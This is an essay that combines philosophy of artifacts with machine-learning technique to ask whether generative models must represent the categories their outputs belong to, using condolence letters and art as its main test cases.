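# Whether generative models must represent the categories their outputs fall under

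## What the question asks

A generative model is a computer system that learns from a large collection of examples to produce new items resembling them, such as text, images or music. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim statistically. The examples are draws from an unknown probability distribution, and training adjusts a neural network until its own distribution is close to the unknown one. That description does not involve categories, but the outputs still fall under categories that people recognize, such as haiku, street maps, portraits and letters of condolence. The members of some of these categories have a purpose as well as a characteristic appearance. The question is whether a system has to represent a category, including what its members are for, to produce things that belong to it.

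Whether a generative model must represent a category depends partly on what counts as representing one. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) notes that a probabilistic model can treat a category as a probability distribution from which one can draw examples, and that generative AI implicitly uses this notion. By that standard, any model that reliably produces condolence letters has the category more or less by definition. But a model of general text has one enormous distribution, in which condolence letters occupy a small region. Its ability to sample from that region leaves open whether anything in the model distinguishes the region from its surroundings.

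### How the models work

Text models predict the next piece of text. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the usual training: developers take fixed-length stretches from a very large body of writing, and the network tries to predict each next word from the words before it, over and over. At first its predictions are no better than chance. Each round of training then adjusts the network so that the word that really came next would have been more probable. (The units are strictly tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words.) The result is a probability for any whole text, built up as a product:

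$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i} p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

To write something, the program draws one token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Lamb (2021), in *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models*, notes that much of the uncertainty is often in the first few steps, since they constrain everything after them. Few kinds of document would begin "Dear Margaret, I was so sorry to hear", for example. Lamb also notes that the network continues real text in training but its own text in use, so small errors can compound. A letter could in principle turn into another kind of document partway through. The procedure has no separate step at which the system picks a kind of document and sticks to it. A large part of the dispute is whether something inside the network does the equivalent.

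Diffusion models, which produce most AI images, work by removing noise. During training the developers spoil each picture $x$ by mixing it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\alpha_t x+\sigma_t\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the noise level, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much picture and how much noise the mixture contains. From the noisy pictures the network learns the score function, $\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)$, which gives the direction in which to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and follows these directions in small steps until a clean picture remains. Lai and colleagues describe the process as running from coarse to fine, with rough structure appearing early and detail late. Training checks only the network's direction at each noise level, just as it checks only a text model's prediction of the next token. In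 the plain form of either method, training does not check which category the finished item belongs to, such as a picture of a cat or a condolence letter.

### Who supplies the category

Much of the time, though, a person asks for the category by name. For images, Lai and colleagues write the request as a condition $c$, which might be a class label or a caption, and use Bayes' rule to split the rule for generating under that condition into two parts:

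$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t\mid c)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)+\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(c\mid x_t)$$

The first term on the right points towards more probable pictures of any sort, and the second points towards pictures more recognisable as $c$. In a method called classifier guidance, a separate network trained to predict labels from noisy pictures supplies the second term. Such a system plainly contains something that encodes the category, because engineers added that network to it.

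The alternative, classifier-free guidance, uses a single network. Developers train it on labelled pictures but blank out the label, typically about one time in ten, so that it learns one direction with the label and one without. Generation then adds $\omega$ times the labelled direction to $(1-\omega)$ times the unlabelled one. At $\omega=0$ the label has no effect, and above 1 the pictures fit the label more closely and vary less. In either method the condition acts during generation. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, includes a derivation showing that the condition leaves the noising of pictures unchanged and affects only their reconstruction.

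For a text model, a prompt is text to continue, and prompts differ by degree in how clearly they indicate the category of the output. "Write a letter of condolence to my neighbour" names the category. "My neighbour's husband died on Tuesday, what can I send her?" describes the occasion without naming the category. "Dear Margaret," provides almost no information about which kind of letter should follow.

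In *Realism and Human Kinds* (2003), the philosopher Amie Thomasson counts customers among the makers of a product if they order it under a quite specific description, even when somebody else carries out the order. She was writing about mechanical production. By the same reasoning, a person who asks a model for a condolence letter and supplies the details might be the letter's maker, or one of them. It might then be enough that this person, rather than the model, knows what such letters are for. The question would remain, though, because the model still has to get from the word "condolence" to a suitable page of text, and the word doesn't supply that text.

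Unprompted generation is easier to interpret because the user supplies nothing, but the categories may still have come from outside the model. A network trained for classifier-free guidance, for example, can run on a blank input, but it saw labels through most of its training.

### A letter of condolence

A letter of condolence has a form, a subject and a purpose. Its form is a greeting, an expression of sorrow, perhaps a memory of the dead person, an offer of help and a sign-off, all on a page or less. Its subject is a death and the person it has bereaved. Its purpose is to comfort that person and acknowledge the loss.

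A text can easily have some of these features without the others. An insurer's letter about a policyholder's death has the subject but doesn't comfort anyone. A mock condolence letter about a broken office coffee machine has the form. A card reading "No words. I'm bringing dinner on Thursday" has the purpose, but it has hardly any of the form and doesn't mention a death.

Some scholars of rhetoric define a genre mainly by its purpose. Miller, in *Genre as Social Action (1984), Revisited 30 Years Later (2014)*, calls genre "pragmatic, not formal or substantive", meaning that the action its members perform makes it a genre. Miller came to this view through the Environmental Impact Statement, a document that US law requires before major federal actions affecting the environment. By 1975 there were some 10,000 of these statements. They shared a label, a legal function and obvious similarities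 in form and content, but Miller concluded that they were not a rhetorical genre, because conflicting scientific, legal and administrative demands left them with no coherent force as actions. If Miller is right, a model could reproduce the form and content of a genre perfectly and still miss the action that defines it.

Purpose matters more to some categories than to others. Thomasson observes that something can be a chair even if its maker wants nobody ever to sit on it, and that some kinds, such as works of art, may have no common function at all. Haiku probably have no common function, but condolence letters do, so they are a better test.

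The answer can differ for the three parts, and someone could consistently say yes for a condolence letter's form and subject but no for its purpose. Much of the form is local. "With deepest sympathy" comes after a closing paragraph and before a name, so a model might place it correctly from the neighbouring words alone. The subject has to stay consistent over a longer stretch. If the opening line says the husband has died, the last line must not treat him as alive. That fact has to remain available throughout the letter, although a text model may get it partly from the earlier words, which stay in its input. The purpose appears in the text only indirectly. People who want to comfort a widow leave out her husband's debts, and a model that has learned from their letters will leave them out too. The omission alone doesn't show whether the model represents the purpose or has only learned that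 such letters rarely mention debts.

### What would count as representing

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, repeats the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that machine learning practitioners apply the word "representation" to essentially any causal intermediary between a network's input and its output. In that sense, every model represents everything it responds to, and the question has a trivial answer. There are three stricter senses to distinguish.

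An internal state encodes a category when one can predict the category from the state. The state then carries information about the category, as smoke does about fire and mumps about measles, to use the stock examples in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). Yetman makes the idea exact with mutual information, $I(X,Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$, where $H$ measures uncertainty. It is above zero whenever learning $Y$ makes $X$ less uncertain on average. To look for encoding, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict some property from a model's internal activity, such as whether the text so far belongs to a condolence letter. Encoding is a weak condition, since even the letter itself encodes its category in this sense if a reader can tell what it is.

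A state represents a category only if it encodes the category, the system uses the state as a sign of the category, and the state can be wrong. These conditions follow three that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) lists as information, use and misrepresentation. Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables behaviour that holds up under small changes in circumstances, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets and also about the ink the printer had in stock, but a walker navigates using only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink.

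Suppose a model is writing an email to a football coach whose team lost a match, and the email begins "So sorry about your loss on Saturday". If an internal state that normally accompanies condolence letters becomes active, and the model continues with "he will live on in all our memories", then that state has misrepresented the situation.

Possessing a concept requires still more. Having the concept of a letter of condolence means having the idea of such a letter, which presumably includes the idea that it is for comforting the bereaved. Philosophers disagree about whether this takes an ability to sort examples, draw inferences, recombine the idea freely with others, or something else. Yetman argues that language models have representations but stays neutral on whether any of them amount to concepts.

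### What kind of "must"

Thomasson separates logical dependence, which we can work out by analysing the ideas involved, from causal dependence, which we have to discover. Money depends logically on agreement about what counts as money. Artifacts also depend logically on their makers' purposes under a standard definition discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which excludes the scraps left when someone tears up a sheet of paper for no reason.

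If "must" is read logically, the claim is that nothing counts as a condolence letter unless its maker had a suitable idea of what it was. This doesn't limit what a machine can print. Even if the claim is true, a machine without that idea can produce a page that matches a real condolence letter word for word, but the page won't be a condolence letter unless a user's idea makes up for the one the machine lacks.

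"Must" can also mean that any system, whatever its design, has to encode the category if its output matches the statistics of real letters closely enough. This is a mathematical claim, and it doesn't apply to a model that generates badly. It covers the purpose of a category only to the extent that the statistics reflect that purpose.

The claim may instead be about the models people have actually built, which we can check by inspecting them. Even if every current model turned out to have an internal state for condolence letters, a different design might do without one. A single accurate model with no such state would refute the claim that accurate generation forces encoding, but it would not affect the logical claim.

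### Four positions

Thomasson holds that a thing belongs to an artifactual kind only if its maker had a substantive concept of that kind and largely succeeded in realising it. If there were earlier makers, the concept must also largely match the one some of them had. On this view, known as concept-dependence, a model that lacks the concept of a condolence letter cannot make one by itself.

*Attempting Art* (Xhignesse 2016) holds that a maker of art must act intentionally under some description (intention-dependence) but does not need the concept of art (concept-dependence). On this view, someone who has no concept of art and sets out to make something else can still make art, if that other thing meets the conditions for art.

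According to the stronger technical view, a model must encode categories to generate text accurately, because the correct probabilities for the next word depend on the kind of text it is continuing. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) formalizes this by expressing the correct prediction as an average over hidden concepts, each weighted by its probability given the words so far.

The opposing technical view is that a model can generate its outputs from local patterns alone, such as which words tend to follow others and which image patches fit beside each other. On this view, people recognize the category in the finished output, but the model needs no internal state that represents it.

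(The vocabulary is not uniform. Juvshik (2021), in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, uses "intention-dependence" for a stronger thesis, that the maker must intend to make a thing of that very kind.)

Thomasson and Xhignesse disagree about what a maker must have in mind, but both think it matters how a thing came about, so even a flawless page of text doesn't by itself show which category it belongs to. The technical views concern how a model produces the page, and either is compatible with either philosophical position. For instance, someone who accepts both Thomasson's position and the local-patterns view could conclude that models on their own produce only excellent imitations of condolence letters.

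The technical views differ mainly on whether the category still improves the next prediction after the nearby words or pixels are taken into account and, if so, whether training leaves a usable trace of the category in the network. Researchers can look for that trace directly. They can also test from outside whether a model that writes condolence letters can pick one out from other documents and explain what it is for. People who agreed on all of this would still disagree about whether the model has the concept, because they differ on what having a concept requires.

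## The view that makers need a concept of what they make

Aristotle held that a thing made by craft originates in the form of that thing in the maker's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* traces the usual modern definition of an artifact to this idea. Thomasson's condition on makers belongs to the same tradition but is stricter, and her case for it rests largely on the failure of simpler accounts.

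### Thomasson's condition

One simpler account sorts artifacts by what they can do, which misclassifies some of them. A broken screwdriver is still a screwdriver, and a metal snow-coaster shaped like a wok is not a wok, even if it could cook a stir-fry. Sorting by what makers intend their products to do handles both cases, but it wrongly excludes a chair that someone builds purely for show.

The psychologist Paul Bloom suggested that a chair is anything people have successfully created with the intention that it belong to the same kind as current and previous chairs. On one of the two readings Thomasson distinguishes, the maker could look at some chairs and intend to make "one of these". But then nobody could have made the first knife, because there were no knives to look at, and a culture that invented knives independently would not have made knives either. This reading is also too broad.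 In one of Bloom's own examples, a chess player can turn a penny into a pawn just by intending it to be one, but someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can't. In others, a madman who heaps up a little dirt and calls it a chair and a two-year-old who flattens some clay and calls it a cup are both satisfied with their work, but they haven't made a chair or a cup.

So Thomasson prefers the other reading, on which the maker needs an idea of what a chair is. Her condition, which covers every kind of artifact, therefore requires the maker to have a substantive concept of the kind, one that largely matches the concept of some group of earlier makers, if there were any. The maker must also act on that concept by setting out to give the thing the features that matter for belonging to the kind, and must largely succeed.

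A concept is substantive if it sets a standard that the product can meet or miss. Thomasson imagines asking someone at a workbench what they are making. The person says "a whitzool" and, when asked what that is, answers "one of these." We would suspect that this person was only messing around. The standard can be vague, can concern function, structure, looks or history, and can take shape halfway through the work.

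The word "largely" allows for bad workmanship and for change. A cup that leaks is still a cup, though a bad one, but if the potter's clay ends up on the walls, there is no cup. For strict kinds such as Peking duck, each cook's concept must closely match that of earlier cooks. Keys are a looser kind, and the concept has changed enough to include the plastic cards that hotels use.

Training a generative model looks uncomfortably like intending to make "one of these", since the only aim is resemblance to the samples. Thomasson allows that later makers can learn a concept from existing copies, so learning from examples is not a defect in itself. But the learner still needs a standard for the thing it makes, and a test of next-token predictions is not a standard for letters.

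It is less clear how much of a category's purpose the maker must grasp. Suppose someone knows the form and subject of condolence letters perfectly but believes they are a legal formality, like a notice to creditors. Thomasson's condition leaves it vague whether that concept largely matches everyone else's, and she thinks it should, because our ordinary terms are vague too. Her later work makes the purpose harder to leave out. As Juvshik recounts in *On the Social Nature of Artifacts*, Thomasson argued in 2014 that the makers of public artifacts intend an audience to recognise that certain norms apply to the product. For instance, it is wrong to scrub pots with a flag, but not with a similar piece of cloth. Likewise, the recipient of a condolence letter is supposed to take it as sympathy and perhaps keep it, and would miss the point by correcting its grammar. A maker with no idea of a recipient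 could not intend anyone to recognise these norms.

### What makers know about their products

Everyone could be badly wrong about what gold is, because whether something is gold doesn't depend on anyone's idea of gold. Thomasson argues that makers can't be that wrong about the kinds of things they make. On her view, a K exists only if its maker had a concept of Ks that it largely fits, so the maker's idea of what Ks are must be mostly correct. People who only use or study Ks can still be badly wrong about them, and even makers are more open to error about Ks from other periods and traditions.

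The philosopher James Nelson challenged this link with a story in which pencils turn out to be alien devices for monitoring humans, and the aliens have created the illusion that they are for writing. Everyone would then be wrong about pencils, including the staff of pencil factories. Thomasson replies that the humans in this story have not made anything. The aliens made the objects, and their concept was of a monitoring device, so there are no pencils. Her reply preserves the idea that makers know what they are making, but she accepts that it also means nobody can be certain of being a maker.

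The argument has an implication for language models that researchers could test. If a model is itself the maker of the condolence letters it produces, it must have a mostly correct idea of what such letters are. So if a model reliably wrote them but was badly wrong about what they are for, Thomasson would have grounds to deny that it was their maker.

### Art, understanding and look-alikes

Philosophers of art have asked for something similar from artists. George Dickie's 1984 theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* (2007) sets out, defines an artist as someone who "participates with understanding in the making of a work of art". A work of art is an artifact of a kind created for presentation to an artworld public, whose members are prepared, to some degree, to understand what they are shown. Dickie defines the artworld as the totality of artworld systems,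 and an artworld system as a framework in which artists present works of art to an artworld public. Critics have objected that commerce would fit the same pattern and that people seem able to make art outside any institution. The definitions are also circular, which makes it hard to say how much "understanding" Dickie requires. Presumably an artist must at least grasp that the thing is for presenting to people who will try to understand it.

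The philosopher and critic Arthur Danto argued that if two objects look alike and only one is a work of art, nothing visible can explain the difference. Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes*, for example, looked much like the cartons in a supermarket storeroom, and the snow shovel that Marcel Duchamp exhibited was an ordinary shovel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danto explained the difference by saying that an artwork has a subject and projects an attitude towards it, usually through a metaphor that the audience has to complete. He also held that the work and its interpretation both require an art-historical context.

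Danto's argument also applies to text. A friend could write a condolence letter, and a program that picks letters of the alphabet at random could produce the same words. Anyone who thinks only the friend's page is a condolence letter has to explain the difference by something other than the wording. But the argument doesn't show that the explanation is the friend's concept of a condolence letter. It could be the custom of sending such letters, or the fact that the friend's letter went to a widow.

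Jerrold Levinson proposed in 1979 that a thing is art if someone seriously intends people to regard it in a way that they have correctly regarded earlier art. Most artists do this with earlier art in mind, but Levinson wanted to include people who have never heard of art. Oppy (1992), in *On Defining Art Historically*, quotes two of his examples. A farmer's wife at a Nebraska country fair sets out an assembly of egg shells and glue for people to look at, and a man living by the Amazon, whose tribe has no art, slips away to arrange coloured stones in a clearing. Levinson credits such people with "art-unconscious" intentions. The man intends the stones to be regarded in a particular way, perhaps for their colour and pattern, without knowing that people have correctly regarded earlier artworks in the same way. Levinson thus moves some way from concept-dependence, since the maker needs an intention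 about how to regard the product but doesn't need the concept of art.

Oppy objects by imagining the same man before there was any art. The stones and the intention are the same, but there are no earlier artworks for the intention to match, so Levinson has to conclude that the arrangement is not art. Oppy can't see why the date should matter. Some categories do depend on the past. For example, a letter can't be a reply unless somebody wrote first. But the person replying knows about the earlier letter, whereas the man with the stones has no contact with earlier art in either version of the story.

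Levinson can accommodate the very first works, because his definition counts the products of the original arts as art. The ancient stones could be included among those products. But any good reason for including them would apply equally to the modern stones, and the match with earlier art would then make no difference, so Oppy's objection seems to succeed.

Another of Oppy's cases helps separate Levinson's requirement from Thomasson's. A painter realises after a few brush strokes that his idea is dreadful. He finishes the canvas to punish himself, intending nobody ever to see it, and then destroys it. He seems to have made a bad painting without intending anyone to regard it in the way people regard art. That is a problem for Levinson, but Thomasson can accept it, because the painter knew what a painting was and largely succeeded in making one.

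The concept of art itself is a harder case for her. Oppy cites a widely accepted history on which nothing much like our concept of art existed until about the seventeenth century, although fourteenth-century painting was surely art. A strict requirement that makers have that concept would exclude those paintings. Concept-dependence is more plausible for narrower categories such as altarpieces, which fourteenth-century painters understood very well.

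### Makers who are overruled

Juvshik defended a close relative of Thomasson's view in 2021, arguing that automated production and mass production are not counterexamples to it. *On the Social Nature of Artifacts* is more critical. It argues against the "artisan model", on which one craftsperson's successful intention settles what a thing is. Suppose a child tries to make pancakes like the ones in the recipe's photograph. She forgets the eggs, leaves lumps of flour in the batter and decides that she has failed, but her parents declare the results to be pancakes and eat them. Georgia O'Keeffe considered *Red and Green II* (1916) a failure and tried to destroy it, but the art world exhibits it as a painting. Coleridge never finished "Kubla Khan", but everyone now counts it as a poem. In each case, the audience's looser idea of the category prevails over the maker's more demanding one.

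Juvshik concludes that a thing can belong to an artifact kind in three ways. The maker's intention may succeed by itself, as when Robinson Crusoe builds a chair alone on his island. The intention may succeed and a social group may also accept the product, which Juvshik thinks is by far the most common case. Or the intention may fail and the group may accept the product anyway.

One can object that the child made bad pancakes, not failed ones, so her intention did largely succeed. Juvshik answers that the line between bad and failed is often vague, and that we should usually believe makers who say they failed. If we never did, every attempt would count as a success of some quality. Still, Juvshik is willing to give up the third route if readers find this unconvincing. Even if the route is kept, the examples do little to challenge the idea that makers need concepts. The child knew what pancakes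 were and was trying to make some, so her case loosens only the requirement that the maker largely succeed.

Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, raises a stronger objection. Suppose that Alexander Graham Bell meant his telephone as an aid for people with poor hearing, as he may in fact have done, and that everyone since has used telephones to talk over long distances. If Bell's concept determines what he made, every telephone of that type is a hearing aid. Defenders could describe Bell's intention more generally, for example as turning sound into electronic signals, but that misreports what he was trying to do. Simon Evnine has a better reply, arguing that when a community deliberately uses an existing thing against its established norms and the new practice takes hold, the users create a new kind of artifact and become its authors. The people who established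 the use of telephones for long-distance talk would then be the makers of the telephone we know, and they had the right concept of it.

This doesn't help with amulets. Suppose the first amulet-maker and all later users agree that amulets ward off evil spirits, but there are no evil spirits. Then they are all wrong. Koslicki suggests that the objects might really be jewellery, and that we should classify artifacts less by what people think of them and more by what they can do, including what they could do after repair. One good reply is that warding off spirits is only part of the concept of an amulet. Juvshik discusses the beaked masks worn against the plague in the seventeenth century. They could not stop the disease, but a maker whose concept also included the beak and the herbs inside it could still largely succeed. Evnine relies instead on a widespread belief among people around the maker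 that the object works. Koslicki would answer that calling such things amulets doesn't show that they form a genuine kind.

Part of the comfort a widow takes from a condolence letter comes from believing that somebody was thinking of her. She might feel differently about the same words if she learned that nobody was, so it isn't obvious that the page can comfort her by itself. Even if what a page can do determined whether it was a condolence letter, its author's understanding might therefore still matter.

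Another worry is that intentions are too easy to form to settle what kind of thing an object is. Oppy imagines declaring that a heap of crockery, broken in a temper, is meant to be regarded as art. Koslicki imagines someone hanging a pen by the window and announcing that it is a thermometer. Thomasson's requirement of success rules out the pen, since nothing about it registers temperature. The requirement is less effective against concepts that are trivially easy to satisfy. *Artifacts' Intention-Essentialism and The Production of Negative and Queer Objects* (Solís, 2025) discusses Evnine's example of the "not-thair", which exists whenever somebody ignores material that could have become a chair. Solís notes that Thomasson could appeal here to her public norms, which restrict the artifacts people can create. The worry is relevant to prompting, where a person may do little more than name a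 category.

### Whose concept it is when a model writes

If a language model has no concept of a condolence letter, the letters it prints may not be condolence letters. Their readers are then like the people who write with the aliens' monitoring devices. Otherwise, somebody else's concept makes them condolence letters, and Thomasson's condition applies to that person, not the model.

The person who types the prompt is the obvious candidate to supply the concept. Juvshik distinguishes three jobs that a lone craftsperson combines: designing a thing, assembling it, and making sure that the assembly follows the design. Of these, Juvshik treats the designer's intentions as central. Someone who tells the model about Margaret's husband, asks for warmth without religion and rejects a draft that sounds like an insurer wrote it has done some of the designing and overseeing. But a student might ask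 for a ghazal because the homework sheet mentions one, without knowing that it is a poem. The student wants "one of those", whatever they are, and lacks the concept of a ghazal just as the would-be pawn-maker who doesn't know chess lacks the concept of a pawn.

Control matters as well as knowledge. Thomasson counts an intention as successful to the extent that the intended features come about "as a direct result" of the maker's activities. It is unclear how directly an image's features result from typing a prompt. Cross, in *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant*, starts with the case of Jason Allen, who won the amateur digital arts competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with a picture from the image generator Midjourney. Allen had spent hours refining the prompt, but in 2023 a US Copyright Office board refused him copyright, finding that the prompt was his only contribution to the generated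 image. That ruling concerns authorship, though, and someone could supply the concept that makes a thing a landscape without authoring its details.

Cross describes two ways to understand what prompters do. On the production view, the image is the work, and the model is either a tool or a collaborator in making it. Film directors delegate most of the labor on a film, and Jeff Koons has described himself as the "idea person" whose assistants do all the making. In the same way, the concept can be Allen's even if the model executed the image. Cross finds both the tool and the collaborator comparisons imperfect. A photographer can know in principle what a lens filter will do, while a prompter can't know exactly what picture will appear. Calling the model a collaborator implies that it has an autonomy many philosophers deny it has.

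On the exploration view, the work is the artist's interaction with the model, and the images document it. Sofia Crespo prompted a generator for pictures of endangered and extinct species. One was the Taurus gudgeon, a small freshwater fish from Turkey. The result did not look like any fish, because there are hardly any pictures of the species online. The image fails as a picture of a gudgeon but succeeds as a record of what is barely documented online, and Crespo clearly had the concept of that kind of work. So even when a prompter supplies a concept, it may not be a concept of what the prompt names.

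In *Growing the Image*, Young and Terrone (2024) argue that Midjourney is a medium, like a plot of land, and compare prompting to gardening. In their view it isn't a tool, because its unpredictability is part of how it is meant to work, whereas an unpredictable drum machine is broken. Nor does acting without direct control make it an agent that deserves credit. Nobody controls exactly how wine splashes into a glass, but the wine earns no credit for a photograph of the splash. Prompters have what Young and Terrone call weak but meaningful control. They can get a sunflower by asking for one, then ask for a taller one and keep revising, but they cannot specify that it fill exactly a third of the canvas. More precise image generators would weaken that part of the comparison.

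The comparison raises a problem for the idea that the prompter supplies the concept. A gardener's concept of a sunflower explains why there is a sunflower by the wall, but the plant has petals because of the seed. Similarly, a prompter's concept may explain why the model produced a condolence letter and not a recipe, but most of the letter's characteristic features come from somewhere else. If Thomasson's "direct result" covers only features that the maker worked on, a one-line prompt supplies too little. Her allowance for customers who place specific orders suggests that a detailed prompt would be enough.

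She counts the designers of manufacturing machinery as makers too, which gives a model's developers a claim to be the makers of its outputs, strongest for narrow systems. Mario Klingemann trained the model behind *Memories of Passersby I*, which Cross also discusses, on thousands of painted portraits from the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries, and the installation generates new portraits automatically. Klingemann chose portraits and knew what they were, much as the designer of a cup-making machine knows what cups are. Developers of a general text model have no such specific intention about most of what it writes. It may produce competent ghazals even if nobody on the team has heard of the form.

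The people who wrote the training data had the concept, and thousands of them had written letters to comfort somebody. But Thomasson's condition requires the letter to Margaret to be the product of an intention to make it, and none of these people intended to write to her. They are the earlier makers whose concept a new maker has to match, and they can't also be the new maker.

A generated letter might resemble a path that forms across a field because many people walk the same way, though nobody set out to make it. Thomasson accepts that this is a path. Her condition covers only kinds whose members must all be intended products, which excludes paths and villages. Somebody could argue that condolence letters are a kind like paths, in which case her principle could be true without applying to them. This is more plausible for lists of ingredients than for condolence letters, because offering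 condolences seems to be something one person does for another.

Finally, someone can supply the concept after the text exists. Solís explains that most philosophers who tie artifacts to intentions accept that a person who brings home a suitable piece of driftwood and uses it as a coffee table has created a coffee table without altering the wood. By the same reasoning, a person could find a generated letter, see that it is right for Margaret, sign it and post it, and so make it a condolence letter even if nobody had prompted the model for one. If a company's software sends the letter and no person reads it first, nobody has adopted it in this way, and the concept would have to come from whoever set up the software.

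## The view that a thing can belong to a category its maker had no concept of

Fourteenth-century painters are a problem for Thomasson's view because they made art before anyone had much of a concept of art. Xhignesse thinks the same is true of much of art history. On this view, art requires intentional action, which is why a clarinet solo can be art and wind in oak leaves can't, but the maker doesn't have to know which category the result belongs to.

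### Intending one thing and making another

Xhignesse starts from the claim, made by the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, that the same action can be intentional under one description and not under another. Oedipus intentionally married Jocasta, but he did not intentionally marry his mother, even though Jocasta was his mother. So whether someone made a thing intentionally depends on how we describe what they were doing.

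Making an F is directly intention-dependent if the maker intends to make an F. It is indirectly intention-dependent if the maker intends to make a G, and making a G entails meeting the conditions for being an F. In the direct case the maker must have the concept of an F, because nobody can intend to make something they have no concept of, while in the indirect case the maker needs only the concept of a G.

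Suppose a seven-year-old girl writes to her grandmother: "I'm sad about Grandpa. I'm coming on Sunday and I'll bring the dog." She has never heard of letters of condolence, but she has written one, because she is trying to cheer her grandmother up after a death. Thomasson could reply that the girl has the concept and lacks only the name. That is fair in this case, since the girl has in mind more or less what such letters are for.

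The reply works less well for a medieval church fresco. Fresco painters meant their work mainly as devotional objects and may not have had our concept of art under any name, yet art historians count the frescoes as art. Xhignesse argues that a theory requiring direct intention would exclude much of the canon, and perhaps the music of cultures such as Bali's, whose practices differ from Western ones. Institutional theories like Dickie's have this problem because they require artists to understand what they are contributing to.

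The argument assumes that the frescoes were art all along. Someone could hold instead that they became art when later people, who did have the concept, started treating them as art, as driftwood becomes a coffee table. Xhignesse also offers no theory of what makes something art, so the conclusion is only that a painter's ignorance of the category doesn't disqualify a fresco that meets the other requirements, whatever they are.

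Some things can only be made on purpose. The philosopher Dominic McIver Lopes, whose work Xhignesse builds on, gives the example of a cyclotron, which nobody could build while meaning to build something else, because nothing else is similar enough. But someone who sets out to build a car could build a sports car without having the concept of a sports car. Condolence letters are more like sports cars, since anyone who can write a kind letter is already close to writing a condolence letter.

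### Incidental and accidental art

Lopes argued in 2007 that there are two ways to make art without intending to. In both, a person intends to make a G without intending to make an F. The making is incidental if the person succeeds and the G is also an F. It is accidental if Gs are not Fs and the person's failed attempt to make a G produces an F.

To illustrate incidental art, Xhignesse supposes that being a triangular prism is enough to make something art. A hiker from a culture without art gets lost and uses her shoelaces and an emergency blanket to put up a shelter in that shape. She has made a work of art, though she only wanted somewhere to sleep. The example of accidental making is a beginner canoeist who tries to make a cruising stroke, gets it wrong and completes a J-stroke instead.

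Lopes accepts that art can be made either incidentally or accidentally, but Xhignesse accepts only incidental art. The hiker deliberately gave her shelter the shape that makes it art. The canoeist intended only a cruising stroke and failed to make one, and the J-stroke he made instead just happened. Accidental art would therefore not get its status from any intention, and the difference between art and nature would disappear. Similarly, we don't usually hold people morally responsible for the accidental consequences of their actions.

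This distinction is less firm than it looks. In another of Xhignesse's examples, the hiker means to walk the Orion trail but walks the Cygnus because a ranger has swapped the signs. Xhignesse first says that she indirectly intended to walk the Cygnus, since she intended to walk "this trail", and later compares her walk to accidental art. Redescribing actions this freely would turn most accidents into incidents. The canoeist, for example, intended to make "this stroke". The best way to keep the distinction is to ask whether the maker intended the particular features that put the thing in its category, as the hiker intended the prism but the canoeist did not intend the path his paddle took.

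Even a result that matches the maker's plan exactly may not be an intentional product. Xhignesse imagines a painter who plans to drop a bucket of paint onto a canvas. He becomes so absorbed in thinking about how to do it that his grip loosens, and the bucket falls too early. The splash might be just what he wanted, but he wasn't yet following his plan when the bucket fell.

Image generators produce many results of this sort. Someone might ask for a plain photograph of a cathedral and get a smear of grey and gold that everyone admires as an abstract picture. On Xhignesse's account, the user has not thereby made a work of art, though somebody could then present the image as art, which would involve a new and direct intention.

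### How art could come before the concept

If makers needed the concept of art before they could make any, it would be hard to explain how art began. Xhignesse explains art's origin using the philosopher Ruth Millikan's account of conventions.

The better-known account, from David Lewis, treats conventions as solutions to coordination problems. Drivers keep to the right because each expects the others to, and expects them to expect the same. This requires quite sophisticated beliefs about other people's beliefs, and it is hard to say what coordination problem the conventions of painting would solve. For Millikan, conventions are patterns of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. A pattern reproduces an earlier one if it has roughly the same form and would have differed had the earlier one differed in certain respects. Westerners eat with forks because the people around them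 do, without needing a theory of forks or a belief that forks are best.

Art could have started in the same way. Somebody paints a bison on a cave wall for their own reasons, and others paint similar ones because that is how people there paint bison. Over many generations, the group develops techniques, favourite subjects and ways of judging the results. Everyone involved acts intentionally, but what they intend is something like "to paint a bison the way my uncle does". By the time anyone has the concept of art, the practice it applies to already exists.

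Xhignesse notes that the story began at least 40,000 years ago, and that we have almost no information about its course until about 2,500 years ago. The thesis therefore turns to a better-documented practice, the "tulipworld" described by Tiziana Andina. Flowers became fashionable accessories in Paris around 1610, first roses and then tulips. The fashion spread across Europe and took hold especially in the Dutch United Provinces. This shows a complicated practice growing out of imitation. But people at the court of Louis XIII already had the concept of a fashion, so it is weaker evidence that a practice can grow up among people with no concept of it.

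Language models seem to meet Millikan's condition for reproducing a pattern. If English speakers had always ended condolence letters with a proverb, a model trained on their letters would end its own with a proverb too. Millikan doesn't require the participants in a convention to have any beliefs about it, or even to be rational. A model could therefore carry on the conventions of condolence letters without the concept of a condolence letter. But Xhignesse holds that the people who carry on an artistic convention also act intentionally, and a model may not.

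### Whether a model intends anything

Xhignesse's account still requires an intention, even if only an indirect one, so it doesn't cover a model that has none. In the 2016 thesis, Xhignesse admits to having no decisive argument that art requires intention, and relies instead on the history of art, which includes no trees or wind-carved rocks that count as art without anyone presenting them as such. In 2018, Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, which an image-generating model produced, for $432,500, as Savčić (2025) recounts in *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects*. The sale weakens the historical argument, but it isn't a clean counterexample, because the people in the collective behind the portrait had intentions about it.

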